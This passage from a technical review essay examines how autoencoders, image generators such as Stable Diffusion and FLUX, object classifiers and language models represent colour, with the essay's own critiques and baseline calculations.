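Each **a**ᵢ is a unit-length direction in colour space that training adjusts, and λ sets the penalty on activity. A colour three units from grey incurs a penalty of 3λ if one of the directions points at it. If the nearest directions lie 45° to either side, the program has to combine them, and the penalty rises to 4.2λ. Training therefore turns the directions towards strong colours that occur often.

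With six directions, the model learned black, white, red, green, blue and yellow. The last four are called the unique hues because people do not see them as mixtures of other hues. The model represents orange by activating red and yellow together, but it never activates red with green or blue with yellow. When Belsten and colleagues rotated the four hue directions together around the light–dark axis, the loss increased. Separate models for the five image collections showed the same general arrangement.

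This is the closest the colour statistics come to human colour categories, but the result depends on several choices. Belsten and colleagues equalised the variances and required the latents to be non-negative. They singled out the six-direction model partly because it matches the unique hues. With four directions, the model has red, yellow-green, and a bluish black and white. With seven, black splits into a brown and a dark blue or purple, and with eight, a violet appears. The six-direction code has twice as many latents as cone signals, so the pressure to compress comes entirely from the penalty on activity.

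Sparse coding divides the colour circle among four latents, each of which responds to a range of hues, so it too has no single latent for hue.

### Autoencoders that convert between colour spaces

Akbarinia and colleagues tested whether opponent colours help a deep autoencoder compress whole photographs. Each network received a picture in one colour space and had to rebuild it in the same space or another. They trained the networks on ImageNet, using the colour spaces RGB, LMS, CIELAB, DKL and HSV.

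Their networks were vector-quantised VAEs. The encoder computes a list of numbers for each small region of the picture, and the model replaces that list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The decoder receives only these entries. With a codebook of eight vectors, the model has 3 bits to describe the colour and texture of each region. Unlike a standard VAE, a vector-quantised VAE adds no Gaussian noise to its code, so the argument about noise and perpendicular axes does not apply.

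A follow-up paper, *Color Conversion in Deep Autoencoders* (Akbarinia and Gil-Rodríguez, 2021), compared the input and output colour spaces more fully. The output space mattered more. With eight-vector codebooks, networks with CIELAB or DKL output reconstructed colours more accurately than an RGB-to-RGB network, and a standard image classifier was 5–7% more accurate on their reconstructions. With 128 vectors the advantage disappeared, as expected if it comes from limited capacity. All the networks started from the same weights and random seed, so the comparison does not show how much the results vary between runs.

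Networks with HSV output performed worst in the classification test. Akbarinia and Gil-Rodríguez suggest that the circular nature of hue caused this, at least when the code vectors were short.

The researchers attribute the advantage of CIELAB and DKL to their weakly correlated channels. But decorrelating the channels by rotating the RGB axes to point along grey and two opponent directions leaves the distance between any two colours the same, so the network would have the same squared errors to minimise. CIELAB and DKL also stretch some directions relative to others, and CIELAB bends the space. Given the correlations between RGB channels in ImageNet, the two chromatic directions have about 10% of the variance. Tripling the scale of both would raise their share to 49%, and poorly encoded colour would then add much more to the error of a network with limited capacity. This fits the researchers'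 observation that the RGB-to-RGB network often got the colour of an object wrong.

Choosing an output space also means choosing an error measure, which is an inductive bias. CIELAB output builds in human judgements of colour, as an Oklab loss would.

Akbarinia and colleagues also tested individual code vectors by setting one at a time to zero and measuring how the colours of 100 rebuilt photographs changed. In a network that converted RGB to DKL, removing one vector turned reddish areas grey, removing another turned bluish areas grey, and removing a third mainly affected luminance. Because these are interventions, they show that the decoder uses the vectors for colour. However, each vector represents one end of an opponent axis rather than the whole axis, much like the latents in sparse coding. Belsten and colleagues note that sparse coding becomes vector quantisation when only one latent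 may be active at a time, which may explain the resemblance.

The RGB-to-RGB network is the fairest test of compression without a chosen opponent target. In this network, as in those with DKL and CIELAB output, removing any one of three particular vectors, out of eight, almost flattened one dimension of colour. Some specialisation by colour therefore occurs without opponent output. But the colours the vectors represented depended on the output space. When the researchers decoded pictures made from a single repeated vector, networks with the same output space produced similar sets of hues, whatever their input space. This pattern was weaker for the RGB-to-RGB network and for networks with shorter code vectors.

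## Colour in the encoders of image generators

Most text-to-image programs contain a VAE trained on photographs. These VAEs were not built to study colour and are far larger than the networks in the colour-wheel experiments, so they can show whether colour factors appear in autoencoders that people use in practice. They are a poor test of compression alone, because they are also trained for other goals, one of which relies on human labels and judgements.

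### Generating pictures inside a code

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. This is slow on full-size pictures, because every step processes every pixel. To avoid this, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder and then trained the diffusion model on its codes. The diffusion model turns a noisy code into a clean one over many steps, and the decoder converts the result to pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion uses this design, as does FLUX, a family of generators from Black Forest Labs.

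The code keeps the layout of the picture. Stable Diffusion encodes a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, so four numbers replace the 192 values in a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Each latent is a channel, such as the first of the four numbers at every position. Later encoders have more channels, with 16 in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 and 32 in FLUX.2.

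A block of one plain colour needs only three numbers, which these encoders can store exactly in their four channels. The bottleneck instead affects edges and textures, which share those channels with colour.

### The losses added to compression

The weight β on the VAE's penalty is tiny in these encoders. Rombach and colleagues set it to about one millionth because they wanted very accurate reconstructions. In the earlier example with two latents, mixing lightness with colour raised the loss by about 1.0β per colour, which would be about 0.000001 here, so the noise may still favour some axes, but only weakly.

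The reconstruction term also includes more than squared error. When a code does not specify the exact position of each blade of grass, the guess with the smallest squared error is the average of all the possibilities, which is blurry. Rombach and colleagues added two terms to prevent this.

The adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell patches of original photographs from patches of reconstructions. The autoencoder's loss falls when the discriminator makes mistakes. This needs no labels, but it trains the autoencoder to make reconstructions that look like photographs as well as accurate copies.

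The perceptual loss compares pictures by their effect on an image classifier. The usual version is LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. A program runs the original and the copy through the classifier and records the activations at several layers. At each position it scales the activations to unit length, giving a list **y** for the original and **ŷ** for the copy. The distance is

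*d* = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖**w** ⊙ (**y** − **ŷ**)‖²

where **w** holds one weight per channel and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry.

LPIPS relies on human supervision in two places. The classifier learned from ImageNet photographs that people had sorted into categories. The weights **w** (1,472 of them for the VGG classifier) come from about 300,000 human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. Their 20 basic distortions included shifts in lightness, colour and saturation, so some of the judgements were directly about colour.

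These labels and judgements may matter little. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time in these tests. Squared pixel error matched their judgements 63.2% of the time, and three classifiers without fitted weights did so between 67% and 69% of the time. Fitting the weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real image-processing programs. Networks trained on photographs without labels did about as well as the classifiers, whereas untrained networks were little better than squared error. A perceptual loss learned without labels might therefore work as well, but the generators' encoders were not trained with one.

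The perceptual loss cannot determine by itself which latent holds which colour. Like squared error, it depends only on the output, so the latents can rotate without changing the loss. But it does change how heavily different colour errors are penalised, and so how precisely the code stores each kind of difference. Santamaria and colleagues mention that classifiers trained on photographs have colour-opponent units in their first layer. A loss built on a classifier may therefore already treat light–dark, red–green and blue–yellow differences separately.

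### Plain colours in Stable Diffusion

Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, passed 300 single-colour images through Stable Diffusion's encoder. They chose the colours from an HSV grid, which they describe as having 12 hues, 6 saturations and 5 intensities. That would make 360 colours, so the exact set is unclear. They averaged each image's code over its 64 by 64 positions, leaving four numbers per colour, and applied PCA to the results.

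The four components accounted for 54.6%, 31.7%, 13.5% and 0.2% of the variance. The first ran roughly from dark to light and had a correlation of 0.72 with the average of the red, green and blue values. The second ran from green to magenta and the third from blue to orange, and together they arranged the hues in a ring. The angle in the plane of these two components had a circular correlation of −0.69 with hue. The minus sign has no significance because the direction of each PCA axis is arbitrary.

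The components also match the encoder's channels fairly well. Channels 1 and 2 account for 98% of the squared weights of the light–dark component, and channels 3 and 4 account for 95% of the squared weights of the two chromatic components. The opponent axes lie about 37° from the directions of channels 3 and 4, so neither channel alone holds one opponent axis. In terms of the four degrees of recovery, the chromatic plane is close to having its own two latents, but those latents encode hue and saturation together.

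Channel 4 also carries shape. Arias and colleagues encoded 80 grey pictures of simple shapes, set some channels to zero and decoded the rest. They scored the results by structural similarity, which measures how well the patterns in two pictures match. On a scale where an empty code scores 0% and the full code 100%, channel 1 alone scored 72% and channel 4 alone scored 56%. Channels 2 and 3 scored almost nothing on their own. But removing channel 4 from the full code lowered the score by only 10 points, so much of its information about shape must also be in the other channels.

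The exact percentages deserve little weight. They divide up a narrow range, since the full code reached a similarity of only 0.49 out of 1 and the empty code reached 0.35. By mean squared error, channel 3 alone did better than the full code. Setting channels to zero also gives the decoder codes unlike any it was trained on. The safer conclusion is that Stable Diffusion's encoder does not keep colour and shape in entirely separate channels.

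### What raw RGB values already give

Neither the study by Arias and colleagues nor the later study of FLUX compares its results with PCA on the colours themselves. The figures in this part come from a separate calculation.

Suppose hue, saturation *S* and value *V* are each spread evenly over their full range. Each RGB channel then equals *V*(1 − *Sw*), where *w* is 0 for the largest channel, 1 for the smallest, and evenly spread between 0 and 1 for the middle one. Each channel has a variance of 0.0754 and each pair of channels has a covariance of 0.0446, so the correlation *r* is 0.59. By the earlier formulas for equally correlated channels, the grey diagonal has (1 + 2*r*)/3 of the variance and each chromatic direction has (1 − *r*)/3.

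| | Light–dark | First chromatic axis | Second chromatic axis | Fourth component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw RGB values | 72.7% | 13.6% | 13.6% | – |
| Stable Diffusion's code | 54.6% | 31.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

PCA finds a grey axis and a plane of hues in the colours before any network has processed them. (A coarse grid changes the numbers a little. With 12 hues, 6 saturations and 5 values, the grey axis has about 76% of the variance if the grid includes black and 66% if it doesn't.) The ring of hues, the light–dark axis and the three-dimensional shape therefore show only that the encoder preserved the structure of its input, not that it discovered anything about colour.

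The code is less orderly than its input on Arias and colleagues' two measures. The first component of the raw values has a correlation of exactly 1 with average intensity, compared with 0.72 for the code's first component. Tracking perceived brightness, which depends more on green, wouldn't explain the lower correlation, because the usual formula for perceived brightness would still give about 0.97. The code's first component must therefore include something else, perhaps some colour or a curved response to intensity.

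The angle in the raw chromatic plane matches HSV hue to within about one degree, so its correlation should also be close to 1. The −0.69 is harder to interpret because this kind of correlation measures each angle from the average angle, and evenly spaced hues have no average angle. The ring may therefore be more orderly than −0.69 indicates.

Two results go beyond the baseline. One is the match between the encoder's channels and colour, since no RGB channel is purely light–dark or purely chromatic. If a four-channel code were rotated at random, some pair of its channels would capture this much of the chromatic plane less than 2% of the time. The evidence comes from a single trained encoder, but its axes are unlikely to have aligned with colour by chance.

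The other is a change of scale. The two chromatic axes together have 0.38 times the variance of the light–dark axis in the raw values, and 0.83 times in the code. The encoder has therefore stretched colour relative to lightness by a factor of about 1.5, or between 1.3 and 1.6 for the coarse grids. Photographs vary much more in lightness than in colour, so stretching the weaker signals would use the code's range more evenly. The perceptual loss could produce the same effect if the classifier is sensitive to colour. PCA on a finished encoder cannot distinguish between these explanations.

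### The double cone in FLUX

In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on FLUX.1 with 400 plain colours drawn evenly from HSV. The first three principal components accounted for 100% of the variance, although the code has many more dimensions. The first component ran from dark to light, the other two arranged the hues in a circle, and distance from the centre of the circle tracked saturation. The colours filled a shape like two cones joined at their bases, with black and white at the tips, as in the usual picture of HSL. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image gave similar results.

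Plain colours vary in only three ways, so any smooth encoder places them on a three-dimensional surface. If that surface bent through many dimensions, three straight axes would not capture all the variance. They capture 100% of it, which shows that the encoder maps plain colours almost linearly. This is enough to explain the double-cone shape, because the RGB cube, standing on its black corner, also widens from a point to a hexagon and narrows to a point again.

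Pach and colleagues interpret the shape as HSL and give a formula for converting between HSL and the code. They first encode eight plain colours as anchors: black, white, and the six pure hues red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. Let **b** and **k** be the positions of black and white, **h** the position of a pure hue, and **o** the average of the six hue positions. A colour with that hue, saturation *s* and lightness *l* then belongs at

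**b** + *l*(**k** − **b**) + *s*(1 − |2*l* − 1|)(**h** − **o**)

The second term moves up the line from black to white. The third moves outwards towards the hue, and the factor 1 − |2*l* − 1| reduces this movement to zero at black and white, which produces the two cones. For a hue between two anchors, the formula uses a direction and distance between those of the two.

The same formula works on raw RGB values, with **b** = (0, 0, 0), **k** = (1, 1, 1) and **o** = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). For a light red with *l* = 0.75 and *s* = 1, the formula adds half of (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) to 0.75 in every channel, giving the correct RGB colour, (1, 0.5, 0.5). The formula matches the standard conversion from HSL to RGB exactly for the six anchor hues, and for hues in between no channel is off by more than about 0.11.

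The formula also remains exact for the six hues if the whole RGB cube is shifted, stretched or tilted, because the anchors move with it. Its success in FLUX is therefore as consistent with an encoder that keeps a distorted copy of RGB as with one that represents hue, saturation and lightness. It does not show that any part of the network computes saturation or has a latent for hue.

Reading a colour back from the code is a stricter test. Pach and colleagues take lightness from a code's height along the line from black to white. For this to match HSL, which gives every pure hue a lightness of 50%, the six anchors would all have to be halfway up, but in the RGB cube they are either a third or two-thirds of the way up. The readings are useful, but their errors are large enough to see. For 26 pictures of plain-coloured walls, the colours read from the finished codes differed from the actual colours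 by an average of 7 units on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. For pictures of objects, the difference was 12.

Pach and colleagues list the walls' average colours and the spread of their codes, so the walls also allow a comparison of scale. In RGB, the 26 colours spread about three-quarters as far across the chromatic plane as along the grey diagonal. In the code, they spread about 1.3 times as far. FLUX's encoder therefore stretches colour relative to lightness by a factor of roughly 1.7, close to the estimate for Stable Diffusion. Two separately trained encoders change the RGB cube in the same way, which is better evidence of a shared tendency than the double cone is.

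### Changing colours during generation

The plain-colour tests show where colours are in the code. Pach and colleagues then changed those positions while FLUX was making a picture, to find out whether the generator uses them.

FLUX generates an image in 50 steps. All the codes begin as noise near mid-grey and move outwards towards their final colours, so the same colour has a different position at each step. Pach and colleagues measured this movement on the 26 walls and corrected for it. They tried changing the colour by adding the same offset to every position in the grid, and by converting each position to HSL, shifting it and converting it back. The offset destroyed texture when applied late, and the HSL shift had little effect when applied early. They settled on a blend of the two at step 9, after which the generator completed the picture as usual.

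On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether generated objects have the requested colours, 9% of objects happened to have the right colour when the prompt did not mention one. Changing the code of the whole picture raised this to 72%, and changing only the object's part of the grid raised it to 68%. Naming the colour in the prompt gave 79%. The prompts were the same with and without the changes to the code, so those changes must have caused the improvement. Colour in this subspace is therefore *used*, in the sense of the four degrees of recovery.

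For a more precise test, Pach and colleagues chose 51 target colours and prompts for plain subjects such as a wall, a rug or a clear sky. The table gives the average differences from the target.

| | No colour given | Colour named in prompt | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 88° | 24° | 8° |
| Saturation | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| Lightness | 22% | 13% | 8% |
| CIEDE2000 difference | 39 | 20 | 11 |

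A random hue would be wrong by 90° on average, so an error of 8° is very good. Saturation improved much less, partly because HSL exaggerates small errors in light and dark colours. For example, a target of light red (1, 0.5, 0.5) has an HSL saturation of 100%. If the picture comes out as (0.95, 0.55, 0.55), the hue and lightness are exactly right and every channel is within 0.05 of its target, but the saturation drops to 80%. Of the 51 target colours, 36 have full HSL saturation, so almost any greyness in the picture counts as an error.

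The breakdown for pictures of objects supports this explanation. When Pach and colleagues changed only the object's codes, the saturation error was 19% for muted colours and 28% for bright ones, but 53% for light colours and 55% for dark ones. Naming the colour in the prompt worked about as badly for light and dark colours. We would expect better control if the code had an axis for HSL saturation, which an encoder with a stretched copy of RGB would lack.

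The intervention shows that the generator depends on this three-dimensional space, but it does not favour any one set of coordinates for it, whether hue-based, RGB or opponent. It moves codes to a calculated position in the space, and a formula based on RGB or opponent coordinates could have given similar positions.

### Photographs instead of plain colours

A plain picture has no edges or texture, so it cannot show how an encoder combines colour with them. Santamaria and colleagues used photographs to study the pretrained encoders of five image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2.

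Adding the same small amount to one channel at every position of a photograph's code shifted the colours of the whole decoded picture in a consistent direction without changing its content. A larger amount also altered edges and textures. The colour difference grew steadily with the size of the change, while structural similarity, measured separately in greyscale, stayed close to 1 at first and then fell.

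Most channels did not correspond to a single opponent axis. One channel usually moved the picture towards a mixture of colours, and several channels could have similar effects; two might both turn a picture green, for example. These encoders therefore organise and use colour, but the channels that carry it generally carry spatial detail too.

Santamaria and colleagues approximated each encoder by a matrix to find the main colour directions. They fitted the matrix to a million 16-by-16-pixel patches from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They then computed its singular vectors, which are perpendicular input patterns ranked by how strongly they affect the code. All five encoders had strong patterns in grey and in two opponent-colour directions.

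As with PCA, some of this opponency is automatic once one of the perpendicular patterns is a uniform grey. Santamaria and colleagues also chose the patterns with large singular values and the most colour variation for their colour plots. The separation into grey and coloured patterns is the informative result, because a code that mixed the two could have strong patterns in, say, light orange and dark blue.

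The method's accuracy depends on how closely the matrix approximates the encoder. One check is to replace the encoder with its matrix, keep the real decoder, and measure how much of the network's normal output the modified network's output explains. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Encoder | Pictures of 64 × 64 pixels | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
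| FLUX.1 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| SDXL | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The approximation is reasonable for all five encoders at 64 by 64 pixels. At 16 by 16, the size used for the main result, it is poor for two of the Stable Diffusion encoders and fails completely for the third. A patch of that size covers only four positions of Stable Diffusion's grid, and the real networks also reconstruct such patches poorly: Stable Diffusion 3's own error rises from 5% of the original signal to 37%. Santamaria and colleagues found similar opponent directions when they repeated the analysis on 100,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and these larger pictures are better evidence for the conclusion.

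For practical colour control, the researchers built a separate set of directions for each encoder. They changed one channel at a time within seven reference objects, measured the resulting shifts in CIELAB, and extracted three main directions from the measurements. CIELAB records every shift as a change in lightness, red–green and blue–yellow, so the opponent colour axes were built into the measurement. The procedure can therefore find colour controls, but it does not independently test which axes the encoder uses to represent colour.

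Santamaria and colleagues controlled the colour of objects by training a small network to predict how far to move along the three directions to reach a given colour. With FLUX.1, this raised the share of objects that matched a numerical colour code from 6% to 81% on one set of colours, compared with 52% for NumColor, a method that changes how the generator processes colour codes in the prompt. On another set, NumColor did slightly better, with 48% against 43%. Large colour changes distorted the objects, because the directions also encode some structure.

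### Encoders trained from scratch

Pretrained encoders cannot show which part of their training produced their colour axes. Santamaria and colleagues also trained their own networks on Tiny ImageNet: plain autoencoders, VAEs and vector-quantised VAEs. Each position in the code covers 4 by 4 pixels, which hold 48 colour values. The smallest networks have three channels, so they replace those 48 values with three numbers.

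The networks with three channels include the plain autoencoder and the VAE mentioned earlier, which each have one brightness channel and two opponent-colour channels. Three numbers are just enough to store the average colour of an image block, so these networks seem to have used nearly all their space for colour. In networks with more channels, colour was spread across several channels and mixed with spatial detail.

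The plain autoencoder is the closest any of these studies comes to a test of compression alone. However, Santamaria and colleagues don't state the loss for these networks, although they give the data, architecture and optimiser. The architecture follows Rombach and colleagues, who trained with the perceptual and adversarial terms, so the new networks may have used them too. In that case, even the plain autoencoder would have learned partly from human labels.

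The evidence for alignment is also visual. Santamaria and colleagues show grids of decoded pictures in which they changed one channel at a time, but they do not measure how closely each channel follows an opponent axis. Such pictures can mislead because, in a nearly linear colour code, adding to a channel and subtracting from it push the colours in opposite directions. A channel at any angle in the chromatic plane will therefore appear to run between two opposite colours. The brightness channel is more convincing evidence, because in a randomly rotated code each channel would usually change lightness and colour together.

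If the alignment is real, the noise argument cannot explain it in the plain autoencoder, and neither can the unreported loss if that loss depends only on the reconstructed picture. One possible cause is Adam, the optimiser Santamaria and colleagues used, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Rotating the latents changes which weights receive large steps, so Adam does not treat all rotations alike, although nothing in its design refers to colour. Training the same networks from many different starting weights, with an optimiser that treats all rotations alike, would test this.

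## Other training objectives and human colour vision

Networks other than autoencoders also develop opponent colours. Santamaria and colleagues point to convolutional networks trained on low-level vision tasks, which concern the pixels of a picture rather than the objects in it. These networks have human-like colour axes and are susceptible to colour illusions. Like image autoencoders, they learn from photographs, so the statistics of photographs may explain the axes in both.

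Sharing three axes with human vision is a coarse resemblance, though. People also divide the hue circle into categories, judge orange to be closer to red than to green, and notice some small colour differences more easily than others. Researchers have compared networks with people on all three. These networks learned from object labels, captions or text as well as from pixels.

### Colour categories in an object-recognition network

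The hue circle is continuous, but people see it as a handful of colours with borders between them. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues asked whether a network develops such borders when it learns to recognise objects. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They froze its weights, removed the last layer and trained a new one to classify pictures of a single coloured word by colour. Each class covered a narrow band of HSV hues at full saturation and value. They then tested the network on words of every hue.

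Suppose two neighbouring bands are centred on red and yellow. If the network codes hue smoothly, the border between the two classes should fall about halfway between them, and moving both bands by 15° should move the border by about 15°. If the network instead has a category border there, the border between the classes should stay in place. The researchers moved the bands in small steps, repeated the experiment with four to nine classes, and found that most borders hardly moved. The combined results gave seven borders, with narrow categories between red and yellow and the widest category in green.

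The borders moved somewhat between runs. The researchers compared the distribution of these movements with those from two simulations. It overlapped by 74% with the distribution for a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with that for a network whose borders followed the bands. It differed significantly from both.

A second method searched for borders from scratch. If a border is real, the network should quickly learn to treat two colours on the same side of it as one class. The search started with 100 random sets of seven borders, briefly trained a new last layer for each set, and made new sets from the best-performing ones over about 40 generations. In 12 repetitions, it settled on nearly the same borders, except between green and turquoise.

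The article's reviewers wanted to see other architectures and datasets, and one noted that the study's only link with people was that they had labelled the photographs. The reviewers also asked for weaker claims about categories arising independently of language. In response, de Vries and colleagues toned down their conclusions and had ten people do a similar task, matching a coloured disc to one of seven others. The colour borders from their more than 12,000 choices were much like the network's. The reported significance test shows only that the observers agreed with one another, and the evidence that they matched the network is a comparison of the plots.

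They also added the following controls.

| Network | Borders found |
|---|---|
| Five other architectures, trained on objects | similar to ResNet-18's |
| ResNet-18, trained to tell natural from man-made scenes | some stable borders, but unlike human categories |
| Trained on objects, with each picture's hues shifted at random | no clear borders |
| Random weights, no training | noisy, with a slight tendency towards stable borders |

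The scene network learned from the same photographs, so their colours alone are not enough to produce human-like colour categories in the last layer. But telling two kinds of scene apart is much simpler than recognising 1,000 kinds of object, and the scene network's last layer may keep less information of every kind. The random hue shifts make hue useless for recognising objects, but they also make all hues about equally common. This control therefore cannot separate the effect of a colour's usefulness from the effect of its frequency.

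How often each colour appears in photographs probably matters. De Vries and colleagues applied *k*-means clustering to the most saturated ImageNet colours. This method compresses each colour into one of seven codes by choosing seven centres that minimise the average squared distance from each colour to its nearest centre. The clusters partly matched the network's borders. The categories were also visible in the network's first layer, well before the layers that represent objects. Some of the structure could therefore come from compressing the colours of photographs, and object recognition could then preserve and sharpen it.

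### Colour geometry from text

A language model trained only on text receives no colours as input, but the words around colour terms may indicate which colours are alike. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Their human data came from 51 people who named 330 standard colour samples called Munsell chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips given that name. They then placed the names in identical sentences and recorded the models' internal activations.

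The researchers ranked all 153 pairs of the 18 colour names by similarity in CIELAB and again by similarity in the model. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. In a second test, they fitted a linear map from the model's activations to CIELAB. They scored the map by the share of variance it explained minus the share it explained after the chips' coordinates were shuffled.

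| Source of the word codes | Rank agreement (τ) | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of neighbouring words | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| fastText, which gives each word one fixed code | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |

A τ of 0.24 means that the two rankings agree on 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The correspondence is real but weak, and most of it does not require a large language model, because BERT's best layer barely beats fastText and its average over all layers, 0.19, is below fastText's score. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Colour names that often occur in fixed phrases matched worse, perhaps because "white wine", for example, gives misleading evidence about the colour white.

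The linear-map scores look more impressive, but part of the information in them comes from how people named the chips. Abdou and colleagues coded each chip by averaging the codes of the names people had given it, weighted by how many people used each name. Even if every name had a random code, the average would still contain the proportions of names used, such as 70% "orange" and 30% "red", and a linear map could turn those proportions into an approximate colour. Shuffling the coordinates destroys this information too, so the control can't isolate its contribution to the scores. The name proportions may explain why simple word counts already score 0.70.

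Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the comparison with five newer text-only models and one trained on both text and pictures. Their main dataset has 8,521 colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages. For each model, they used its activations to build a table of similarities between the descriptions, built a second table from CIELAB, and compared the two using centred kernel alignment. This method subtracts the average similarities from each table, scales both tables to the same size, and sums the products of matching entries. The score is 1 for identical tables and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

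For English, they separated 2,916 descriptions containing a basic colour term such as "red" from 1,761 without one, such as "dull teal". The table gives the scores of the four models they tested on the full set.

| Model | Basic term: best layer | Basic term: last layer | No basic term: best layer | No basic term: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
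| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Loyola and colleagues describe a window of perceptual alignment in the early to middle layers, followed by a collapse. For descriptions with basic terms, however, alignment was highest at layer 0 in three of these models and at layer 1 in the fourth. Layer 0 only looks up a stored code for each word or part of a word, and the researchers averaged these codes over the description. "Dark green", "light green" and "bright green" get similar averaged codes because they share a word, and they also name similar colours. This overlap would produce some alignment even if the model did not represent green as closer to blue than to red. Repeating the analysis with a random code for each word would show how much of the alignment score comes from shared words.

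Words shared by descriptions within each language could also inflate the agreement between languages. The descriptions of a matched set of colours had similar layouts in different languages, with scores of 0.56–0.71 at layer 0, falling to 0.29–0.56 at the last layer. If English speakers use "green" for a group of chips and Spanish speakers use "verde" for much the same group, the descriptions of those chips will be close together in both languages. That agreement shows that the speakers name colours alike, but not that the model has linked the two languages.

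Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations. One probe distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy in an early layer of Mistral-7B, where guessing would give 50%. Warmth is therefore decodable, though a probe could reach much of this accuracy by learning which words name warm colours. They argue that layers with better alignment perform better on such tasks, but only 12.5% of their 120 correlations between alignment and performance were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

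### Colours that occur together

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, which could explain why such different systems would agree. For a case study on colour, they sampled 300,000 pixel colours that occurred within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and estimated how often each pair of colours appears together. They converted these statistics into a table of dissimilarities, then used multidimensional scaling to place the colours in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched the table as closely as possible. They kept the best of 1,000 fits.

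*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also presents two layouts made from language, using 20 colour words in short sentences such as "This color is red". It shows all three layouts next to the same colours in CIELAB. The pictures look alike, which is evidence that the arrangements are broadly similar, but comparing them by eye is a looser test than computing a score such as Abdou and colleagues' τ.

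This case study is in one respect a stronger test than the colour-wheel experiments. RGB input already places orange between red and yellow, whereas counts of which colours occur together would be the same if each colour had an arbitrary symbol in place of its RGB values. Orange can still end up between red and yellow, because shading and blurred edges put similar colours side by side in photographs. Colour geometry can therefore come from the data even when the input coordinates don't contain it, and the training task doesn't have to be reconstruction.

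Later papers dispute the wider hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that common similarity measures rise with a network's width and depth, whatever it has learned. Correcting for this removes most of the global convergence, but networks still agree about which items are close neighbours. *Back Into Plato's Cave* finds that even this agreement, usually measured on about 1,000 items, falls substantially with millions of items, and that what remains is coarse. A test on 20 colour words could not detect either problem. *Reality and Practice* accepts that networks converge but argues that they converge only on a statistic of the data, namely which things occur together. That is also the more cautious reading of the colour case, since photographs taken under different lighting, or by cameras with different filters, would give a different table of co-occurrences.

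### How closely networks match people

CIELAB distances are only a stand-in for human judgements of colour similarity, so some researchers have asked people directly. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) collected similarity judgements through an online survey and found that standard image networks diverged from those judgements.

Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) compared 16 networks with human similarity judgments of 93 colours. Only the CLIP networks, which learn by pairing pictures with their captions, matched the fine structure of the judgments, according to *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026).

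One of the methods in that comparison, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, is unusually strict. It takes two tables of distances between colours, one for people and one for the network, and searches for the pairing of colours that makes the tables agree best, without using colour labels. A good match requires red to pair with red. If the hues in both tables formed a perfectly even ring, every rotation would fit equally well, and red might pair with green. Only irregularities, such as wider gaps between some neighbouring hues than others, can determine the correct pairing. A network could therefore place the hues in the right order around a circle and still fail this test.

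*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) applied the same method to language models. GPT-4's colour similarity judgments aligned well with people's, and GPT-3.5's aligned less well. GPT-4's alignment is better than Loyola and colleagues' low scores would suggest, but they measured internal activations rather than similarity judgments.

Captions are not the only kind of training to come out ahead. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared 11 image encoders, all vision transformers, with a model of colour names based on a survey of 2,496 people. The model has 86 overlapping categories, and a colour can belong partly to several, such as red and dark red. For every pair among 330 chips, the researchers compared the difference in category membership with the difference between the network's codes. They then removed the part of the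 correlation that CIELAB distance could explain:

(ρ₁ − ρ₂ρ₃) / √((1 − ρ₂²)(1 − ρ₃²))

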